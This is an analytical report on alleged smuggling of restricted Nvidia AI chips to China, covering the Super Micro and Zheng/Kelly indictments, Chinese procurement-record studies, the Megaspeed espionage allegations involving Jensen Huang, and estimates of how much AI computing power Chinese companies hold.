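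Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors began an investigation. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It repeats the charges against Liaw and Chang, adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and connects the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore company founded by Alice Huang. In November, 范 had still described the two matters as separate.

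Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a report produced with AI tools from the department's announcement and news coverage. After Super Micro put a hold on sales to Megaspeed in early 2025, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. Shao is also a fugitive, and the charges against him are unproven.

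### The Zheng and Kelly case

Federal prosecutors charged another group of three in March 2026: Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive in New York; Stanley Yi Zheng, his Chinese business partner; and Tommy Shad English, who lived in Atlanta. According to Gerut, prosecutors say the three began working together in May 2023, when Kelly created a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". They allegedly used it to discuss what chips were worth in China and how to persuade sellers' compliance teams that the end users were in Thailand.

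In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million. About 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China under rules BIS issued that month. The seller's compliance controls stopped the deal. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. The court papers include a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 with the seller's name blacked out. The model number matches a Super Micro server, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, but prosecutors did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

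The most damaging evidence may be the men's own messages. In March 2024, Kelly sent Zheng what looked like a draft pitch for new partners that described selling Nvidia chips to buyers in China as "lucrative". Zheng replied 28 minutes later: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said they had already told other people, Zheng answered that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

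Police arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. In mid-May prosecutors had not yet decided on formal charges and had until June to do so. If the accusations are true, ordinary compliance checks were enough to stop the first order, which outsiders placed using false papers. In the New York case, the alleged smugglers included a co-founder of the company, who could work against the checks from inside.

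### Purchases by Chinese institutions

Chinese public bodies publish notices for many of their purchases, including computers. A notice may name the buyer, the seller and the exact chip model, so researchers can search the notices for restricted Nvidia products. But a notice seldom shows how the seller got the chip.

Reuters' 2024 investigation *Tech war China acquired US restricted Nvidia AI chips* examined tenders for servers with restricted chips. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the earthquake administration of Hubei province. The 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers, and Reuters could not determine whether they had supplied chips bought before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Nvidia said that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders did not show any of its partners breaking the rules.

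#### Covert Compute

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published more recent data in *Covert Compute* on 9 September. It searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 for purchases by universities and research institutions, and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers lacked the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

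Old stock is a less plausible explanation for these purchases than for the ones Reuters found, because these took place about two years after the November 2023 rules. A dealer could still have sold second-hand or warehoused chips, so C4ADS describes its findings as ways restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users.

In the second part of the study, the researchers used trade data from 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of a single server in the Lui case.

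Trade data show a restricted chip only if someone named it on the paperwork. A smuggler who declares "computer parts", or puts servers in unmarked boxes and lies about the contents, will not appear. The 50 shipments over three years were worth less than 3% of what New York prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

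The same bias could make smuggling seem more amateurish than it is, because careless exporters and small dealers leave more traces in such data than professional networks do. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), which used the same method, identified six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also draws on indictments and investigative reporting, gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

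C4ADS had already helped The New York Times search more than 100,000 procurement records in 2024, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. These trade records are more informative than a tender alone because they show a possible supply route, but they cannot confirm that the servers sent to Beijing were the ones from Taiwan.

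#### WireScreen's count of military requests

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also publishes records of some of its purchases. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. He identified 374 organisations involved, including military units, defence universities, state-owned companies, shell companies and commercial middlemen.

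In about 500 of the 3,800 records, military units tried to obtain Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, which relays a New York Times report on the data. The records run from 2019 to 2025 and cover A100, A800, H100 and H800 chips. Some notices name the chip, and others list specifications that identify it. The buyers came from nearly every branch of the military and included units working on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks.

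Each request shows that a unit wanted a chip, but the unit may have received a Chinese substitute or nothing, so the requests cannot be counted as 500 smuggled shipments. The period also begins three years before the first general controls. The general chip rules did not cover the A800 and H800 until November 2023, although separate American rules restricted sales to military users. Judging how well the controls work would require knowing how many requests came after each chip was restricted and how many ended in delivery.

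Other features of the records suggest an undercount. Costello found that sellers frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese server systems, and that military buyers increasingly turned to middlemen, shell companies and rented computing. A search for Nvidia's name would miss much of this, and secret units may not publish notices at all.

The total also depends on which buyers are counted as military. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, which uses WireScreen data for a different purpose, counts contracts from buyers on the US Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and buyers whose names are concealed in the records. It leaves out universities that do defence work but are not on the Entity List. Such universities could appear in C4ADS's data and in a broader count of military buyers, so the two studies' figures should not be added.

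Even with these limits, the WireScreen data are good evidence that the PLA kept looking for Nvidia chips after the controls began, but much weaker evidence about who brought the chips into the country.

### Private profit or state direction

The November report raises the question of whether smugglers work for themselves or for the Chinese state. The trade should look different in each case.

| | If private profit drives the trade | If the state directs it |
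|---|---|---|
| Customers | Smugglers search for buyers | Officials tell smugglers whom to supply |
| Allocation | Chips go to whoever pays most | Chips go to users that officials choose, even at a lower price |
| Money | Customers and traders pay | State bodies pay, perhaps through front companies that serve several networks |
| Losses | Traders stop when the trade no longer pays | Shipments continue at a loss |

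The way smugglers find customers suggests that they work for private profit rather than for the MSS. Kelly allegedly wanted partners who could find buyers needing chips for AI, cloud computing or cryptocurrency mining. He would hardly have needed such partners if the MSS had given him a customer. The messages in the New York case also read like sales pitches. In July 2025, according to Inquisitr, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "Catch up the early market share!"

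American officials have mostly described the motive as profit. Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the New York case, said the defendants lied "all to drive sales and generate revenues". In the Zheng and Kelly case, an FBI official spoke of people "seeking to profit by supplying hostile nation states", according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good".

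But these statements are mostly about the sellers, who may be working for money even when the buyer works for the state. A broker who earns a commission on each server doesn't need to know why the customer wants it. Prosecutors also know much more about the people they can arrest in California than about whoever placed the order in China. The public evidence would therefore look fairly commercial even if Chinese officials were organising some of the demand.

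In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the prosecutor Bill Essayli spoke of people who endanger national security "for profit", while the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Both statements can be true, since a smuggler can sell to a government for profit. Rozhavsky did not name an agency, and if he was using the phrase loosely, Lui's customer could have been a ministry, a public university or a state-owned company.

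The allegations against Shao go further because they concern someone on the Chinese side. Prosecutors say one of his companies develops components for missile and radar systems, and that the customers he helped to supply included a conglomerate with military ties. If they prove this, it will show that servers from an alleged commercial smuggling network went to a company connected to the armed forces. It would not show that the armed forces or the MSS ordered the smuggling, since a defence supplier could also take part for profit.

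The procurement records support a similar distinction between the state as a customer and as an organiser. PLA units are part of the state, yet many of them looked for chips through published notices and commercial middlemen, which would be odd if a secret government programme were already supplying them. The MSS could be helping only a few favoured users and leaving everyone else to the market.

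Sellers may have hidden American chips inside "domestic" servers to avoid the attention of foreign investigators who read the notices. They may also have been hiding the chips from Chinese officials, who want public bodies to buy Chinese products. If so, one part of the state was unknowingly paying for chips that another part was trying to replace, which would suggest that the purchases were not centrally directed.

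None of the American charges described here is known to name the ministry. 范 found no mention of it in the public charges up to November, and Inquisitr's account of the December indictment describes military connections but no role for the ministry.

The cases fit best with a commercial trade that has some state customers, but they do not rule out the ministry protecting or financing parts of it. Tracing the payments could help settle this, because someone has to pay for the servers in advance, even though a smuggler may not know who the final customer is. If the $176 million that EarthMade received came from an AI company, that would suggest ordinary business. If it came from a front company that had also paid for servers in supposedly unrelated cases, it would be much harder to explain as private profit.

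## Megaspeed and the espionage allegations around Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed International of Singapore is the only chip buyer examined by American investigators that US officials have connected to the MSS. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, worked with the ministry to spy on Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. No prosecutor is known to have charged her or Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November 2026 and got his job back 11 days later.

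### The company and its customers

Megaspeed rents out computing power. Its customers use Nvidia GPUs to train and run AI models, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews profile. The chips are supposed to stay in data centres in South-East Asia, so a company in Beijing could use them remotely without importing any.

Megaspeed existed before it entered the chip business, although some accounts call Alice Huang its founder. In three years it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Its assets grew from $75 in 2022 to nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Singapore records cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money*, a Newsweek newsletter by Tatlow and Feng (2026).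 The $3 billion is more significant than the $75, which only means the company was dormant, because a new company rarely raises that much unless its backers already know who the customers will be.

The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). At about $280,000 per server, the price in the EarthMade case, that sum would buy about 17,000 servers, or 137,000 chips at the usual eight per server. The real number is probably lower, since newer servers cost more and the total may include networking equipment. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of these chips went to China.

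Megaspeed's ownership is unclear. Singapore's government describes Alice Huang as "one of the key controllers" but does not name the others. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still a Chinese company after November 2023, delivering advanced chips to Megaspeed without a licence broke American law, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Huang's Chinese citizenship would not trigger the licence requirement, which depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

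The Financial Times reported that customers in China wanted an offshore shell company to get around the controls, and that Megaspeed convinced Nvidia in 2023 that it was a legitimate buyer. The Australian broadcaster ABC cites this reporting in its explainer *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The reporting suggests that demand from companies, rather than an order from a ministry, started the business.

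Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, has ties to Megaspeed. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments for renting computing power. Such prepayments would let a young cloud company order servers before it had any income. Apex could not have bought the restricted chips itself without a licence, because its parent is in China. But American rules generally let Chinese companies rent such chips abroad until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the practice. Megaspeed could therefore have served Chinese customers legally with some of its chips while someone smuggled others.

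### The inquiries in Washington and Singapore

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), on 12 November 2026. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the US government's account in a joint statement four days later.

| Date | United States | Singapore |
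|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an inquiry into possible export violations | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs begin investigating Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; Commerce officers inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Police interview her on the day of the inspection and take her passport |
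| July 2025 | | Police and prosecutors ask US officials for help in getting information from Super Micro |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against her, warn her and bar her from returning |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | |

The two governments were investigating different questions. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for false declarations made in Singapore when companies bought servers. They knew that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, but needed records from other countries to find out whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

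Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro, which supplied servers relevant to the investigation, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. The missing information matters more since the December indictment, in which American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of arranging servers for a man who financed Megaspeed's purchases.

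In February 2026, the Singapore police concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed offences connected with the declarations. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and gave her a "stern warning". The decision therefore does not clear her, though a stern warning is not a conviction. She might have been hiding smuggling, or only trying to stay out of trouble. She left Singapore on 26 February, the day the police returned her passport. Singapore and Taiwan have both barred her, according to *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal* (Stan, 2026).

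Singapore said that it never investigated her for espionage, so its findings are not evidence against the American claim that she was a spy. Its police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

The U.S. Justice Department took over the lead after the June 2025 inspection and opened a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is among the three defendants named in the December indictment.

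The Entity List decision covers Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to American export rules, and can expect to be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the government's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the government did not say any diversion had occurred. Alibaba says it will fight the listing and that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

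### The charges against Li Ming

On 27 February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the purchase of servers. Prosecutors accuse one of them, a Chinese citizen named Li Ming, of falsely telling a supplier in 2023 that a Singapore company called Luxuriate Your Life would use the servers. The offence is the false statement, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers went to China.

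The charges do not name Megaspeed, but a later press report said that Li, who is accused of deceiving a server supplier, also had a role there. Even if this is right, it would not show that he bought the servers for Megaspeed. The timing makes a connection plausible, because 2023 is also the year Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer. A court would need evidence of who paid for the servers and where they went.

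By July 2026, Singapore had charged four people and four companies with server fraud and related offences, some of which carry up to 20 years in prison. The government's statement on Megaspeed mentions these cases but does not name the defendants. Li is presumably not one of the six people still under investigation, since he was in Singapore when prosecutors charged him.

### What US officials say about Alice Huang

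The New York Times published the spying allegation on 29 October 2026. According to the article's opening paragraphs, quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), Alice Huang was already under scrutiny for possibly steering Nvidia chips to China, and American officials "had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset". While watching her, they reportedly discovered her close relationship with Jensen Huang.

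On 6 November the newspaper named the agency as the MSS, which US officials believed had recruited her (Moon 2026, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*). On 22 November, one day after the report on Chen Yixin's working group, the newspaper added that she had been in contact with an official linked to the ministry from 2025 until late 2026. On 8 December it reported that several other current and former Megaspeed executives had also been in contact with the ministry (Kurunç 2026, *Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China’s Spy Agency, NYT Says*).

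These claims are not equally strong. Recruitment implies some kind of agreement. "In contact with" could mean that she sent regular reports, or only that she answered an official's calls, which a Chinese businesswoman with relatives or property in China might not feel free to ignore. Newspaper summaries of the story also vary, with some saying that American officials "concluded" and others that they "suspect".

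All four reports come from the same newspaper and rely on American intelligence that the US government has not published. They are good evidence that American agencies suspected her, because the joint statement confirms a serious interest in her company and Jensen Huang later confirmed a relationship. But the joint statement is about export controls and does not mention espionage. Nobody has said publicly what information she allegedly passed on.

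### Jensen Huang's admission and resignation

Jensen Huang first replied on 29 October, in an interview with Bloomberg News reported in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). He said his dealings with Alice Huang concerned Megaspeed and were "completely normal", and that the US government had not told him of its suspicions about her. He also said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's installations of its chips and "counted every one".

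Ten days later, on 8 November, he admitted to an affair. Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into the reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The company said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. He resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

His admission makes his first answer look misleading, so his other assurances in that interview deserve less trust. It does not show that he gave away secrets or knew of any smuggling. The allegation is that an intelligence operation targeted him, which could have happened without his realising it.

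His remark about counting chips is more relevant to the smuggling allegation. A full count would be good evidence that the chips were still in Megaspeed's data centres on the day Nvidia looked, but it would not show who was using them over the network or where they went afterwards. Dummy servers like those in the New York case could also have fooled the people counting. If Nvidia was satisfied with what it found, it is odd that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records. Nvidia may have been acting out of caution.

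Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang, days after its chair had said that it "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia said that the directors were satisfied with his candour and that "input" from senior US officials had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump said there was "no reason to believe" that it posed one.

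The board made this decision before its investigation had finished. A committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, is to continue the investigation, and Jensen Huang has promised to cooperate. Nvidia also set up a second committee to oversee export controls and national security, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. The government's input may have been well founded, but it concerned the risk of letting Huang return. Nobody has published what officials told the board about past events.

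### The $3.6 billion in government money

On 20 November, company filings and findings from Strider Technologies, an American company that searches public records for security risks, pointed to about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding through firms tied to Alice Huang's family or associates. They did not prove that the Chinese military had used the computing power.

This is the closest thing to public evidence of a state role in the case, and unlike the intelligence claims, it comes partly from documents that others can check. The amount equals three-quarters of the $4.8 billion that the Megaspeed affiliate reportedly spent on equipment.

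That comparison does not show that the government money paid for the equipment, because Alibaba's prepayments could have bought the same servers. To establish the link, investigators would have to trace specific payments from a Chinese public body, through the connected firms, to a server supplier.

The kind of funding also matters. A city government might have invested in a data centre to attract jobs, a state bank might have made an ordinary loan, or a public body might have bought computing services. Each would put government money into the network without officials needing to know how the company got its chips. China's government finances so much of the technology industry, through vehicles such as the Big Fund, that many companies with no connection to the MSS have received state money. A transfer from a known MSS front company would be far stronger evidence, but the findings include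 no such transfer.

### The denials

Beijing has called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication" and a "smear". These denials cover the claim that Alice Huang was a spy, but not whether Chinese companies used Megaspeed to get restricted chips, which Beijing might not regard as wrongdoing. In late November, users of Chinese social media could still post her name, but censors heavily restricted comments about spying. They would have reason to do this whether or not the comments were true.

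Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that its business is legitimate and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. If she did, she had already left for most of the period when she was reportedly in contact with the MSS-linked official. The later claim about other executives is more damaging to Megaspeed because some of them still work there.

Alice Huang has not commented since the news broke, and her whereabouts are unknown. Reuters could not reach her, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). She would have good reason to keep quiet during a criminal investigation whether or not she is guilty.

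### Questions in Congress

Members of Congress have asked what Jensen Huang did and why the government took so long to act. The Republican leaders of three House committees asked him to explain his dealings with Alice Huang, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). After Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, legislators from both parties called for an inquiry into the administration's ties to the company.

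The case against the Commerce Department rests mostly on timing. The department began its inquiry in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but the company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The department added it 17 months after the inspection and less than four weeks after the first New York Times report. Officials need only find a significant risk of diversion to list a company, and they may well have had enough evidence for that in 2025. If so, publicity rather than new evidence explains the timing.

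The Commerce Department has a reasonable defence for not adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Justice Department had taken over the case, and a public listing can prompt suspects to destroy records or leave the country. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed, so a listing would have added less than it might seem. But Nvidia's "no sell" list did not bind every server seller. An Entity Listing would have warned other suppliers to look more closely, though it would not necessarily have stopped an order in another company's name, like the one Super Micro's co-founder allegedly sought through a Japanese company.

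A committee with members from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, votes on these decisions along with Commerce. Congress could usefully ask whether anyone on that committee proposed listing Megaspeed in 2025 and, if so, who objected.

There may also have been a political reason for the delay. *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026) cites a New York Times report that officials had briefed President Trump on the intelligence about Alice Huang, and that he chose not to act because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade relations with China. The joint statement says it is meant to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, but it does not specify which reports were wrong or mention the briefing. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since the president could have declined to act on the espionage claim while the criminal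 investigation went on.

### What the case shows about the working group

If the American officials are right about Alice Huang, the MSS had a source close to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. This would fit the working group's reported task of gathering intelligence on the semiconductor industry. Jensen Huang knew Nvidia's production plans and its largest customers. He had also lobbied the Trump administration to relax the controls on sales to China, so he might have known what officials were considering before Chinese buyers did.

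The case is weaker evidence for the group's other reported task, helping companies acquire and smuggle chips. Megaspeed became an Nvidia customer in 2023. The Commerce Department became suspicious of it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025. Alice Huang's reported contact with the MSS-linked official began only in 2025. The ministry may therefore have approached someone who was already a successful chip buyer and knew Jensen Huang, though American agencies may have missed earlier contacts.

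Tatlow and Feng give another reason to doubt that this was a planned operation. If it was a sting, they write, the company's finances were "really bad tradecraft", because a dormant company that suddenly has billions of dollars attracts attention. An intelligence service that wanted to protect a source would have made the business grow more slowly. This objection applies only if the ministry designed Megaspeed. If it recruited an existing trader, it had no control over how conspicuous she had already become. CNN quoted the opposite view, that it is "incredibly hard" not to see a "Chinese state-sponsored network" for getting around the controls. The government funding gives that view some support, but it does not show that the MSS directed the company.

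Even a proven link to the MSS would not necessarily show that Chen's working group was involved. Provincial bureaus run their own sources, as the Jiangsu bureau did in the GE case, and one of them could have recruited Alice Huang without instruction from a group in Beijing. The reports do not identify which part of the ministry the official worked with. Contacts with several Megaspeed executives would make a purely personal connection less likely, but some of those contacts could have been routine, since Chinese law lets the ministry demand help from any Chinese company.

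Messages from an MSS officer telling Megaspeed what to buy, or which Chinese customers to supply, would connect the ministry to the chips. The trial of Super Micro's co-founder, due in March 2027, could reveal some of the correspondence about Megaspeed's orders. His lawyers will want to know who the customers were, and prosecutors have already had to explain who was paying.

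## How much computing power is at stake

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese AI companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, roughly a seventh of the world's 20 million. Smuggled chips made up about a sixth of the Chinese total. The companies bought the rest legally from foreign makers or from Chinese makers such as Huawei, or rented them in data centres abroad.

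An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Analysts divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit does not measure memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models.

The table gives the best recent estimate for each source, counting chips accumulated up to about the end of 2025.

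| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

These add up to about 3 million, slightly more than ChinaTalk's own total, which used a lower figure for smuggling. Smuggled and rented chips together make up a little over half of the 3 million. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) put their share at "almost half".

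Two other calculations gave similar results. In a second article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen the first figure, but warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. The three sources inside China in the table also add up to about 10% of the world's stock.

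### Smuggled chips

The later estimates of smuggling build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied that they had about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

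ChinaTalk extended the CNAS method to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The estimate was sensitive to single news stories. American prosecutors' announcement of the Super Micro case in March 2026 raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations about chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false accusations and for shipments that never arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The allowance for unnoticed smuggling matters most. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators have found if they notice 80% of the trade, and ten times what they have found if they notice 10%. Epoch AI's middle guess was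 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers inside China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This method gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method, and combining the two gave 660,000.

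These estimates partly share sources, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Both of Epoch AI's methods rely on press investigations, and some of the same chips appear in both. Epoch AI's dealer method and ChinaTalk's estimate both follow CNAS, so a mistake by CNAS about the size of a typical dealer would affect all three estimates.

Two unproven cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's list. One is the Super Micro case, which Epoch AI counts as about 80,000 chips. The other is Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, though Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips having been smuggled to China. Prosecutors have since connected the two cases, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

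Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have good reason to deceive Malaysian customs and less reason to deceive Chinese customs. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third port and the two governments classify them differently.

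Researchers can individually identify only a tiny fraction of the chips in these totals. C4ADS found 56 in half a year of Chinese purchasing records. None of the estimates separates chips that the MSS helped to obtain from chips that traders smuggled on their own, so the 660,000 figure covers the whole trade.

### Legal purchases

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are public companies that report their sales. Chinese customers bought A100s until October 2022, A800s and H800s for about a year after that, and then about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s made up about three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide without a special version for China.

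H200 sales could quickly raise the legal total. US licences reportedly allow each Chinese customer to buy up to 75,000 H200s (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so seven customers buying the maximum would more than double the total. ChinaTalk left these orders out because regulators had not cleared them.

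### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies rent chips openly. In December 2025 Tencent, the internet company that owns WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Such rentals were legal under American rules at the time.

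To estimate the total, ChinaTalk listed the foreign data centres that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others are known to use, guessed a range for each, and multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered centres. The largest uncertainty was a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs and ByteDance uses.

King instead estimated lower and upper limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent. Her lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million sold worldwide and subtracted those owned by companies that don't rent out chips and those used by the leading American AI developers, which left about 9 million. Chinese companies would have to rent all of these to reach the upper limit, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000. Cloud providers could settle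 the question from their billing records, but they don't publish them.

Rented chips can be used both to train models and to run them. ChinaTalk doubted this, arguing that the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data centre would rule out large training runs. A reader objected that the delay is not much of a barrier, which is probably right. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so an engineer in Beijing can start the job and wait. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

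### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon accounted for most of the rest. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips they sold, but it is less certain how well the chips work in large clusters.

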